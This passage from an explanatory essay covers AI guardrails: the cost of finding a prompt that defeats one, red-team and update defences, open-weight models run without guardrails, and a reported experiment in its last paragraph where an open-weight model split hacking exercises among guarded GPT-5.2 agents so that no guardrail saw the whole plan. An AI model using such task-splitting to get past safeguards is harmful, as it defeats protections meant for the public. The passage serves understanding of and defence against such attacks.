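Every useful guardrail very plausibly has some prompt that defeats it, even if Vassilev's proof doesn't settle the matter. But that prompt could be easy or very hard to find. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and each attempt costs a cent, an attacker spends about $1 on average, so the guardrail is useless against a determined attacker. A guardrail that fails once in a trillion attempts is also imperfect, but it is still useful because defeating it would cost $10 billion on average.

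Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't tell attackers how to construct a prompt. According to NIST's summary, he recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against each one they find, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. FAR.AI's estimates, from $58 for one model to more than $14,000 for others, suggest that providers can raise this cost considerably, though $14,000 would not deter a government or a large criminal group.

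### Models that run without the check

All these remedies work only if the provider runs the model. Anyone who runs a copy from published weights can leave the guardrail out. The developer can publish a guardrail alongside the weights, as Meta does with Llama Guard, and a company that wants to protect its customers can install it, but someone who wants the model to write ransomware has no reason to. No provider sees that person's requests, so account-level monitoring and rapid updates can't help.

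The developer therefore has to rely on safety training and on filtering the training data, both of which have the weaknesses described earlier. It can also withhold a model whose abilities would be too dangerous without a guardrail. It has to decide this before release, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

An open-weight model can also help someone misuse a guarded one. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself. It solved 36.7% to 40% of them when it directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2, each of which had only part of the task. A guardrail on GPT-5.2 would receive only those parts, while the full plan stayed on a computer that the provider doesn't control.
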